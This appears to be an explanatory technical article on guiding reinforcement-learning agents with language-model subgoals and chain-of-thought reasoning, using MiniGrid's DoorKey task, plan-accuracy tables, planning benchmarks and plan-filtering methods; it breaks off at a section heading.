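# Guiding reinforcement-learning agents with language models' step-by-step reasoning: methods, benefits and reliability

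## Reinforcement learning, rare rewards and step-by-step reasoning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play backgammon, Go and video games and to control robots. Learning is slow when rewards are rare, because an agent that has not yet succeeded has almost nothing to learn from.

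Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, offer a possible way round this. They can write out, step by step, how to approach a task before the agent has tried anything. In some systems, a separate language model gives the agent intermediate goals, extra rewards or tips. In others, the language model is itself the agent and reasons in text before it acts. Here, *learner* means the agent that reinforcement learning trains, *adviser* means a separate language model whose reasoning guides the learner, and *guidance* means whatever the adviser supplies.

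### The learning loop

At each time step, the learner receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a reward and a new observation. It chooses actions using a *policy*, written π, which is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start to success or a time limit.

The learner tries to maximise the *discounted return*, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less because the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

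Most methods also estimate how good a situation is. The *value* V(s) is the return the learner can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. Their difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the *advantage*. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes it as a measure of how much better an action is than following the policy. Suppose a learner standing at a locked door with the key in hand can expect a return of 0.4 if it follows its policy, and 0.6 if it opens the door first. Opening the door has an advantage of 0.2.

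Two algorithms recur in this field. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the action value of every possible move. The agent usually picks the move with the highest estimate and occasionally picks a random one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between acting with the current policy and adjusting it so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. PPO also removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round, typically 20% either way, so that one lucky batch of experience does not ruin a working policy.

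The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, and the learner often sees only part of it. Researchers call such a task *partially observable*. The learner then has to carry information forward from earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, treats this as the general case, in which the learner updates an internal state after every action and observation. In Atari games, for example, a single screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames.

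### DoorKey, and why rare rewards are hard

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes MiniGrid, a library of small two-dimensional grid worlds. Its DoorKey task is a convenient running example. A wall with a locked door divides a room in two, with the learner and a key on one side and a green goal square on the other. The mission is to "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal" (Farama Foundation, *Door Key* documentation). The grid comes in sizes from 5×5 to 16×16.

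The learner has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door directly ahead) and done. DoorKey can be solved without drop or done. The learner sees a square of 7×7 tiles in the direction it faces, but not through walls or closed doors. It receives this view as numbers rather than a picture, with three integers per tile for the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked.

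The reward for success is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and the reward for failure is 0. With a limit of 250 steps, a learner that reaches the goal in 12 steps receives about 0.96, and one that takes 200 receives 0.28. The reward is called *sparse* because the learner receives nothing for intermediate steps such as picking up the key or opening the door.

In the smallest grid, the outer walls and the dividing wall leave three open squares on each side. If the learner starts at the top left facing down, with the key two squares below it, the door immediately to its east and the goal at the bottom right, twelve actions solve the task: forward, pick up, left, left, forward, right, toggle, forward, forward, right, forward, forward. A learner that chooses uniformly at random among seven actions produces that sequence with probability (1/7)¹², or about 1 in 13.8 billion.

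The true chance of success is far higher than that, because many other sequences also succeed. The learner can bump into walls, turn the long way round or wander for a hundred steps and still arrive. Even for this particular sequence, removing the two unneeded actions from the learner's choices would improve the odds to 1 in 244 million. The earlier figure illustrates only the scale of the problem. Each further action that has to be right makes a sequence seven times less likely, and the larger grids need many more actions.

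The learning algorithm does little to ease this problem. If the first thousand episodes all fail, every reward is 0 and the value network learns to predict 0 everywhere, so the advantages PPO computes from them also shrink to about 0. Picking up the key then gets no more credit than walking into a wall. DQN has the same problem, because it trains each action value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and both are 0. *Words as Beacons* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent as dependent on serendipity. After a first success, the agent still has to work out which of its many actions contributed to it.

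In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) measured how much training an agent needs when rewards are rare, using a set of 19 instruction-following levels, also called BabyAI, built on MiniGrid. They gave a reward only for a completed mission and counted the episodes PPO needed to reach a 99% success rate. They then counted how many demonstrations from a hand-built expert program a similar network needed to reach the same success rate by imitation.

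| BabyAI level | Task | Average length of a demonstration (steps) | PPO: episodes needed (thousands) | Imitation: demonstrations needed (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | reach a red ball among other objects | 5.4 | 261–334 | 50–62 |
| PickupLoc | pick up an object described partly by its position | 6.1 | 1,447–1,643 | 204–241 |
| PutNextLocal | put one object next to another | 12.4 | 2,186–2,727 | 245–323 |
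| GoTo | find an object in a maze of nine rooms | 56.8 | 816–1,964 | 341–409 |

The learner needed more than two million episodes to learn PutNextLocal, a task that an expert finishes in about twelve steps. Rare reward is only part of the reason. The learner also had to work out what the instructions meant, and the maze level took fewer episodes even though its solutions are far longer. A network trained by imitation, which saw the right action at every step, needed several times fewer episodes than the learner, but still hundreds of thousands. The difference gives a rough idea of how much good guidance helps.

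Agents have also succeeded by exploring better, without any outside knowledge. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player earns the first points only after crossing a room of hazards and fetching a key, and DQN made almost no progress. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits a 2020 system with success across 57 Atari games, using a higher-level controller for learning in the different games. Since enough experience can solve some hard-to-explore tasks, guidance from language models has to compete on speed and cost.

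### Chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer or action. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out, and the model imitated the format on a new problem. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, more than doubled its score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit, and often wrote fluent but illogical steps that lowered their accuracy.

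Wei and colleagues also tested why step-by-step reasoning helps. In one test, the model replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character of the equation needed to solve the problem, so it generated extra text with no content. In another, it gave its reasoning after the answer. In both tests, accuracy was about the same as without any steps. This is decent evidence that the model uses the written steps to reach its answer, at least in arithmetic.

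A prompt can elicit step-by-step reasoning without including solved examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the resulting text back with a request for the final answer. This raised one OpenAI model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They found no gain on questions of everyday common sense. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on one such test, CSQA, though PaLM improved on others.

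Both techniques rely on the wording of the prompt. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained specifically to reason, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning, where the question is the state, the written response is the action, and the reward is high when the final answer is right. These models do better on problems with many steps but cost more per answer, which matters if an agent consults one throughout millions of training episodes.

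This text could help a learner because the language model was trained on an enormous number of written procedures, including ones in which someone fetches a key and then opens a lock with it. To an untrained DoorKey learner, the key is an integer on a tile, no more connected to the door than a wall is. One of Wei and colleagues' worked examples comes close to what a learner needs. Asked to bring something that is not a fruit, the robot in the example chooses an energy bar and then lists its steps: find it, pick it up, find the user, put it down.

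DoorKey's mission text nearly spells out the plan, so the benefit of step-by-step reasoning is easier to see in BabyAI, where some instructions name a destination without mentioning that a locked door is in the way. On GoToImpUnlock, the level that isolates this difficulty, expert demonstrations average 110 steps, and a network trained on a million of them still failed about 13% of the time. A reader who knows about locked doors can fill in the missing step, but general knowledge does not include the fact that a MiniGrid key opens only a door of its own colour, or where the key is in a particular room.

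### Where reasoning can enter

A language model advising a reinforcement-learning agent can suggest *subgoals*, intermediate states such as holding a key, for the agent to reach in order. ELLM, for example, uses a language model to suggest goals for exploration. The model can also write or supply the reward function, as in Eureka, where it drafts reward code and revises it based on training results. It can give advice about actions, as in SayCan, where it scores how relevant each of a robot's possible actions is and the system combines that score with an estimate of the action's value. Alternatively, the agent can itself be a language model. Reinforcement learning can train it directly on the task, as in GLAM, and it can also write a chain of thought before each action.

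The twelve-action DoorKey solution shows why subgoals in particular look attractive. Picking up the key takes two correct actions, opening the door five more, and reaching the goal another five. If the learner could master each stage separately, starting where the previous one ended, random search would need on average 49, 16,807 and 16,807 tries. That is about 34,000 in total, compared with 13.8 billion for all twelve actions at once. Real learners forget, and they cannot start each stage exactly where the last one ended, but the difference is still large enough to explain the interest in subgoals.

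### Three separate questions about reliability

Researchers can judge whether a plan is right from its text and the environment, without training a learner. A plan can be *unsupported*, meaning that it relies on something false about the environment, such as a second key that does not exist. It can be *incoherent*, meaning that its steps contradict one another or come in an impossible order, such as opening the door before fetching the key. Advice can also be *unstable*, changing when the same model is asked the same question twice. Wei and colleagues warned early on that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths". When they read 50 chains of thought behind wrong answers to GSM8K problems, 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence and the rest were nearly right. Of 50 chains behind right answers, two had reached the answer by coincidence.

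The quality of a plan does not determine whether it speeds learning, so that has to be tested by comparing how many episodes the learner needs with and without guidance. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured how often their adviser named the wrong subgoal, built a statistical model of those mistakes, and trained learners on subgoals with similar errors. The learners still needed far fewer steps than rival methods did. A correct plan can also be useless if the learner cannot tell when it has completed a step. Faster learning does not prove that the reasoning was responsible, either. In the Ruiz-Gonzalez experiments, the adviser received the full starting layout while the learner saw only its 7×7 window, so some of the gain may come from the wider view.

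It also matters whether the agent acts on the reasoning, especially when the agent writes its own. An agent that writes that it needs the key and then walks to the door lacks *reasoning–action consistency*, because its action is not the one its reasoning calls for. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the action. If the agent writes that it needs the key and walks to it, but would have done so whatever the text said, its reasoning is consistent with the action but unfaithful. This failure is harder to detect because the action matches the reasoning. Wei and colleagues thought a chain of thought could suggest how a model reached its answer, but they left open how to characterise the underlying computation.

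## How a language model makes a plan, and how often the plan is right

An adviser reads and writes only text, so before it can help a DoorKey learner, a program has to describe the room in words or symbols, ask for a plan, and convert the reply into a form the learner can use. Errors can occur at any of these stages, so a wrong plan may come from either a misread map or bad reasoning.

### Describing the room

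Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues draw the room as a grid of characters. In their codes, the smallest DoorKey room, set out as in the twelve-action example, would look like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0
0 V 8 x 0
0 x 0 x 0
0 2 0 3 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

Here 0 is a wall, x is floor, V is the learner facing down, 2 is the key, 8 is a locked door and 3 is the goal. Positions are given as (column, row), counting from zero at the top left corner, so the key is at (1, 3), the door at (2, 1) and the goal at (3, 3).

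Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, compared a grid of this kind with three other ways of describing BabyAI rooms: full sentences, a compact list of objects with their colours and coordinates, and directions relative to the learner. In relative directions, the key in DoorKey would be two tiles ahead of the learner and the locked door one tile to the learner's left. Jain and Grossmann judged the character grid the most consistent and reliable but gave no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, describes BabyAI rooms in sentences that begin "You see a" and then name an object and its location. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, made 77.6% average progress on the benchmark's five BabyAI tasks. Most models did worse when they also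 received images.

Whether a model succeeds at all can depend on how the task is described. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved mazes with high accuracy when the prompt contained an adjacency list, which names the squares that each square connects to, but not when the same mazes were described in other ways. A plausible reason is that an adjacency list already shows which moves are possible, so the model can follow links from (1, 1) to (1, 2) to (1, 3) without working out where the walls are. In a character grid, the square below the learner appears a whole row later in the text, so the model has to count characters to find it.

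The amount of information in the description matters too. The Ruiz-Gonzalez adviser received the full layout, but its learner did not. In *STO-RL* (Gu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a method that trains a learner on recorded attempts, the language model also received a complete map, while the learner received only its own position and, in some mazes, its velocity. Jain and Grossmann describe the adviser's input as the state of the environment, but their algorithm encodes the learner's observation, so it is unclear whether their adviser received more information than the learner.

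### Asking for the plan

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues put three prompts to the adviser at the start of an episode, each building on the replies before it. They began by asking what the model knew about MiniGrid. They then supplied the meaning of each character in the grid and asked the model to describe the state. Finally, they asked which subgoals would be best, with a reminder that locked doors need keys. The reply had to name objects rather than movements, include the final goal, and consist of a numbered list with a short instruction and a pair of coordinates on each line. For the DoorKey room, a correct reply would be:

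1. pick up the key (1, 3)
2. open the locked door (2, 1)
3. go to the goal (3, 3)

They call this sequence a chain of thought, but the model has little opportunity to reason in writing about a particular room. In the published prompts, the grid appears only at the end of the last prompt, which also forbids any text beyond the list. Any written reasoning therefore concerns MiniGrid in general and the meaning of the symbols, and the model has to work out the route through the room without writing anything down.

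Jain and Grossmann ask their adviser, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, to reason about the current situation. Every five or ten steps, they send it the character grid, the mission and the learner's last five actions. It returns its reasoning, the number of one action, and a subgoal from a fixed list, in that order. In their example, the mission is to reach a purple key north of the learner. The adviser's reasoning is that the learner already faces north, so moving forward is the most efficient first step. It then returns 2, the code for moving forward, and the subgoal of going next to an object. Putting the reasoning first makes sense, because Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after an answer did not improve it.

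A prompt can also supply knowledge that the researchers hope to get from the model. For example, the reminder about locked doors tells the model the central rule of DoorKey. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing background information about the environment from the planner's prompt made the guidance less effective over a million training steps.

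The names used in a problem can also affect how well a language model plans. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave a model block-stacking problems and gradually replaced the words for the facts of the problem with unfamiliar symbols. The possible moves and the shortest solutions stayed the same, but the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% with every name replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more badly formed actions and more actions that the rules did not allow. A language model advising an agent would probably also be somewhat less useful in a game that called a key by an unfamiliar name, such as "blicket".

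### Turning the reply into guidance

A learner's network works with numbers, so a program has to convert the language model's reply into numbers. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. The first turned a subgoal's coordinates into a distance from the learner. The second turned the named object into the same three integers that represent it in the learner's view. The third used a small language model to convert the instruction into a list of 384 numbers.

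The sentence version caused trouble because the adviser could word the same subgoal in many ways, and each wording produced different numbers. *Large Language Models for Structured Task Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and Del Ser, 2025), a later version of the work, lists every sensible phrase in advance, such as "pick up the yellow key", and replaces each instruction with the closest one. This makes the input consistent, but it also turns every badly worded or mistaken instruction into some valid subgoal.

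Gu and colleagues reward the learner according to the stage it has reached, so their prompt asks for an ordered sequence of stages and the squares that belong to each one. The program can then look up the learner's stage from its position. For a small U-shaped maze, ChatGPT 5.0 put the top corridor in one stage, the connecting passage in the next, and the bottom corridor with the goal in the last.

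Parsing can fail even when the model has a good plan. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) describes many ad hoc decisions about how to extract an action from a reasoning trace. Extraction was difficult partly because some models fell into repetitive loops, a known weakness of small models. A record with a separate action field makes extraction easier, but researchers reporting accuracy still have to decide whether to count an unreadable reply as a wrong answer.

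### How plans go wrong

An adviser's plan is unsupported if it tells the DoorKey learner to fetch a red key when the only key is yellow, or to open a door at (2, 2), where there is a wall. *SpatialWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images, includes a manual review of 100 failed attempts. In some, the agent tried to interact with objects that were not in view. In others, it lost track of its position or declared the task finished too early.

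An incoherent plan can fail even if every object it names is real, because its steps are in the wrong order or some are missing. For example, "go to the goal" leaves out the key and the door. In a game much like DoorKey, the agents in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* often walked straight towards the final tile and ignored the coloured keys and locked doors on the way. They had identified the goal but had not worked backwards from it to the steps they needed.

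A plan can also be *infeasible*, meaning that the learner cannot carry out a step from where it stands. The DoorKey learner starts next to the door but faces down, so toggling immediately would do nothing. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Qwen3-4B, a small model with no extra training, controlled seven agents that clear up dirt in a shared world. The prompt gave each agent's position, the direction it faced and the nearest dirt. Across 5,250 calls, the model fired the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and otherwise did nothing, so it never turned an agent to face the dirt. Larger models do much better, but the example shows an advantage of subgoals over action-by-action advice, because a subgoal such as "open the door" leaves the turning to the learner.

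Unstable advice is harder to detect, because researchers have to ask the same model the same question several times. The accuracy figures below come from one reply per level, so they can't show whether the advice is stable. There is some indirect evidence of instability. Jain and Grossmann found that advice about individual actions was less consistent and needed more prompt tuning than higher-level guidance. The models in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tended to work through a repeated question from scratch instead of using their earlier results, so nothing ensured that the second answer matched the first.

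*MIRA* (2026) describes a case from a DoorKey variant in which GPT-o4-mini and Gemini gave different advice after being told that the learner had already explored enough and that no key was visible. The learner probably had the key already, so discouraging toggle would discourage the action that opens the door. Advice to toggle less and move more would make sense if the learner were still looking for the key, but the learner's performance dropped under this mistaken advice. Neither model could tell whether the learner had the key, because the prompt gave only a partial view and did not include what the learner was carrying.

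### Accuracy before any training

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues measured plan accuracy on a much larger scale, testing three open models on 1,000 random levels in each of six MiniGrid environments. The models were Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen1.5 (72 billion) and DeepSeek Coder (33 billion). In the two MultiRoom environments, the learner passes through a series of rooms. In the two KeyCorridor environments, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In the two ObstructedMaze environments, it also has to get a ball from behind a locked door, and in the harder one, 1Dlhb, another ball blocks the door.

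An oracle, meaning a source of perfect subgoals, supplied the correct list for each level. The scoring program cleaned up the model's reply, merged near-duplicate subgoals, and compared the two lists item by item. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of subgoals with exactly the right coordinates, and the second is the percentage that named the right object.

| Environment | Subgoals per level | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
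|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoomN2S4 | 2 | 92 / 93 | 71 / 56 | 33 / 26 |
| MultiRoomN4S5 | 4 | 54 / 55 | 36 / 35 | 12 / 16 |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 3 | 97 / 98 | 98 / >99 | 33 / 91 |
| KeyCorridorS6R3 | 3 | 91 / 93 | 88 / 96 | 37 / 76 |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlh | 3 | 99 / 99 | 67 / 74 | 43 / 74 |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlhb | 4 | 45 / 49 | 41 / 48 | 23 / 52 |

In KeyCorridorS3R3, DeepSeek was better at deciding what to do than at reading the map. It named the right object 91% of the time but gave the right square only 33% of the time, and its subgoals were on average 2.6 squares away from the correct ones. This model would therefore have guided a learner well with object names but poorly with coordinates.

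The MultiRoom results show a different weakness. These levels need no key, and their doors are the only objects to interact with, yet Llama named the right object only 55% of the time in the four-room version. The model has to work out which door comes next, which depends on how the rooms connect. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the models handle logical sequences such as key, door, ball well, but lack the spatial reasoning to order a series of rooms. The prompt probably widened this gap, because it stated the rule about keys and locked doors and identified the ball as the final goal, which is most of the KeyCorridor plan, but included nothing comparable about how rooms connect.

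### Why the accuracy of single steps can mislead

A learner that follows a plan to the end needs every step to be right. If each subgoal were right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* subgoals would be perfect with probability *pⁿ*. In MultiRoomN4S5, 54.0% of Llama's position subgoals were right, so about 8.5% (0.54⁴) of its four-step plans should have been perfect. The table compares this estimate with Llama's actual plans.

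| Environment | Single subgoals right | Perfect plans expected if errors were independent | Perfect plans observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoomN2S4 | 92.1% | 84.8% | 85.9% |
| MultiRoomN4S5 | 54.0% | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| KeyCorridorS3R3 | 97.4% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| KeyCorridorS6R3 | 91.4% | 76.3% | 80.2% |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlh | 98.7% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| ObstructedMaze1Dlhb | 44.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

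In five of the six environments, Llama produced more perfect plans than expected if its errors were independent, and in MultiRoomN4S5 it produced about twice as many. Its errors were concentrated in some levels, leaving others entirely correct, presumably because some layouts are easier to read. The scoring also clusters errors, because omitting one door from a plan puts every later door in the wrong slot.

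In ObstructedMaze1Dlhb, by contrast, perfect plans were rarer than independent errors would predict. Independent errors at Llama's rate would have produced about 40 perfect plans in 1,000 levels, with roughly a one in a billion billion chance of producing none, but Llama produced none. The other models did nearly as badly. Qwen's position subgoals would have produced 27 perfect plans under the same assumption, but produced one. Since three models with different training all failed on this task, the cause is more likely to be in the task or the prompt than in any one model.

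The prompt's wording is a likely explanation. It describes code 3 with the words "the ball is the final goal of the environment". That is true of the ball behind the door, but the learner must first move a different ball out of the way. The codes do not include colour, so the grid does not show which ball is which. A model that takes the prompt literally would not be expected to list a ball as an intermediate step. Such an omission would also fit Llama's average accuracy of 1.8 out of four. When plans are compared slot by slot, a four-step plan that leaves out its third step scores two, and one that leaves out its second scores one.

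If this explanation is right, a one-line change to the prompt might have helped more than a stronger model. The explanation also shows why average accuracy describes an adviser poorly, because a learner can average out random mistakes over many episodes but not systematic ones, which recur every time.

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained their learners on simulated subgoals because a language model answers only 0.2 to 0.5 queries per second, while a MiniGrid environment can run at 1,000 to 3,000 steps per second. The simulation corrupts each subgoal independently, at the measured error rate. It would therefore give the learner a perfect plan in about 4% of ObstructedMaze1Dlhb episodes, although the real Llama never produced one. In MultiRoomN4S5, it would give fewer perfect plans than the real model.

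### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so Jain and Grossmann read a random sample of 30 hints from their three BabyAI environments. The hint matched the optimal action in 73% of cases, and the model read the character grid correctly in 76%. When it had read the grid correctly, its action followed soundly from its reasoning 84% of the time.

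These figures suggest that some hints were right by luck. If 76% of hints were based on a correct reading of the grid and 84% of those also used sound reasoning, about 64% had both. Since 73% of hints were optimal, at least 9%, or about three in 30, recommended the best action despite a misread grid or faulty reasoning. Misreading the grid also seems to have been a slightly bigger problem than faulty reasoning, since it affected 24% of hints, while faulty reasoning affected 16% of the rest.

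The sample is too small for a precise estimate. With 22 optimal hints out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 86%. The percentages also do not quite fit the sample size, since 76% of 30 hints is about 23, and no whole number out of 23 gives 84%. Each of the three tasks takes place in a single room with no locked door, so the audit does not test whether the model can order the steps of a longer plan.

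Gu and colleagues tested ordering more directly by giving ChatGPT 5.0, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max the same map of a maze with several dead ends and asking each for an ordered sequence of stages. They judged the overall order largely correct for all four models, but two sequences sent the learner into a dead end in the upper right of the maze. One of these also put the dead end straight after the starting area, although those two areas do not touch.

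The prompt was again partly responsible. It required the stages to cover every open square in the maze, so the model had to include the dead end somewhere. Adding it to the stage for the central area would have been harmless, but giving it a separate stage made a detour part of the plan. The sample reply that Gu and colleagues publish from their default model, ChatGPT 5.0, also gives the dead end, the upper-right corridor, its own stage, the third of four. The comparison used only one maze, which is not enough to rank the models. Gu and colleagues report that learners trained on the flawed sequences still performed competitively.

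### Does asking for reasoning improve the plan?

Little of this evidence helps establish whether step-by-step reasoning makes an adviser more accurate. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues, and Jain and Grossmann, always asked for reasoning and did not compare it with asking for the answer directly. Their accuracy figures reflect the model, the room description and the prompt together, so they do not show how much the reasoning contributed.

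The most direct comparison comes from chess, one of several games in which *LMAct* (2024) tested models with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the board was given as an image or in FEN, a compact one-line notation for the position, but not when it was given as a drawing made of characters or a list of the moves so far. It helped three Gemini models in some cases but not others. These models are old and chess is very different from DoorKey, but the lack of benefit with character drawings is relevant to advisers that receive rooms in that form.

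Models trained specifically to reason show a clearer advantage. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ordinary and reasoning models on 300 Blocksworld puzzles, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, and on a version with meaningless names. The reasoning models did better on both. One of them, QwQ-32B, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) to solve a puzzle with disguised names, partly to work out what the names meant. Because the study compares different models, some of the gain may come from training rather than from writing out the steps. An adviser that wrote 20,000 tokens per question would be hard to use at every fifth step of training because of the computation required.

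### Planning benchmarks and the models of 2026

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether language models could plan at all. Most of the evidence came from classical planning, in which a formal description lists the objects, the starting facts, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A description of DoorKey, for example, would include the rule that opening the door requires the learner to hold the key and stand at the door, and changes the door from locked to open. A program can use such a description to check any proposed plan exactly.

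PlanBench, a benchmark that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, states problems of this kind in ordinary language. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes PlanBench's Mystery Blocksworld test, which keeps the rules of the block-stacking puzzle but systematically renames the objects and relations so that a model cannot rely on familiar words. Early models did badly on the original puzzle and worse on the renamed version. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024), Stechly and colleagues argued that step-by-step prompting did not fix this. It helped with Blocksworld only when the worked examples closely matched the problem, and the benefit faded as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

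Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that this conclusion no longer held for newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with a validation program. The tasks were also far harder than PlanBench's, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. They repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, and compared the models with conventional planning programs, which random names do not affect.

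| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Tasks solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best conventional planner when tasks used ordinary names and nearly matched it when they used random ones. Recognising familiar puzzles cannot account for most of this success. The model's reasoning showed that it recognised four domains despite the random names, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. In the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names than with ordinary ones.

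Cheaper models have improved as well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets when asked directly, against 76.6% for GPT-5 mini and 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the strongest models, Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, produced a legal and complete solution every time in the main test of 960 attempts each, without tools or feedback. They fell short only on length. Astra's solutions averaged 8.3 moves longer than the shortest possible, and Opus's averaged 13 moves longer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the rules in 98% of attempts, but only about 85% of their legal plans were complete. Slightly long plans are a minor problem when guiding a reinforcement-learning agent,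 because an agent that knows which subgoals to reach can find a shorter route between them.

These results do not transfer directly to the accuracy table for MiniGrid. The three advisers in that table are open models from around the time of GPT-4, so a current model would very probably make fewer ordering mistakes. But an adviser's task is harder in one respect, because it has to extract the relevant facts from a drawing of a room, sometimes a partial view, whereas a formal planning problem states them exactly. *LLM-BabyBench* (Choukrani, Malek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an adviser's job by testing planning and reasoning in a text version of BabyAI.

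Conventional planners also need far less computing power. Corrêa and colleagues ran theirs on a single processor core, often for a few seconds per task, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. DoorKey's rules fit on a page, and anyone who wrote them down formally would get perfect plans from a conventional planner. A language model is useful as an adviser when nobody has written the rules down, but then no validation program can catch its mistakes.

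## Checking a plan before the agent uses it

For tasks without written rules, researchers have tried filtering plans by how confident the model is or by whether it gives the same plan repeatedly. They have also tried asking a person when in doubt, and having a language model write the rules as well as the plans. Any such filter can pass a bad plan, which misleads the agent, or block a good one, which leaves the agent to explore without guidance.

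### Confidence and repeated answers

During training, *MIRA* queries its adviser, a language model, when its stored plans have not helped for several episodes in a row. The adviser returns a short plan, such as "turn left, move forward, toggle", or names an action to discourage. A *screening unit* accepts or discards the suggestion. If the probability of each of its L tokens is available, the unit takes their geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), and accepts the suggestion if the result is at least 0.65. Otherwise, it requests three answers and accepts one only if at least two agree.

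The geometric mean of a plan's token probabilities can be high even when a crucial word has a low probability. If nine tokens in a ten-token plan have probability 0.95 and the tenth has 0.05, the plan scores 0.71 and passes, even if that token is the choice between "left" and "right". A doubtful word lowers the score even less in a longer plan.

The case for repeated answers comes from the arithmetic of voting. Suppose the question is whether the learner already holds the key, and each answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five answers is right if at least three are:

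10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time with five answers and 78% with three. But a two-out-of-three rule can't reject anything on a yes-or-no question, because at least two of the three answers always agree. It can filter answers only when there are more than two options. On a yes-or-no question, requiring all three to agree would accept an answer only 37% of the time, and 93% of the accepted answers would be right.

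*MIRA* tested three rules on DoorKey, requiring two, three or all four of four answers to agree. The loosest rule let in more advice early but produced slower improvement overall. Under the stricter rules, the agent benefited later but then improved faster, and it reached about the same final level under all three. The experiment compared learning curves and did not count how many bad suggestions each rule caught.

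### When the answers share a mistake

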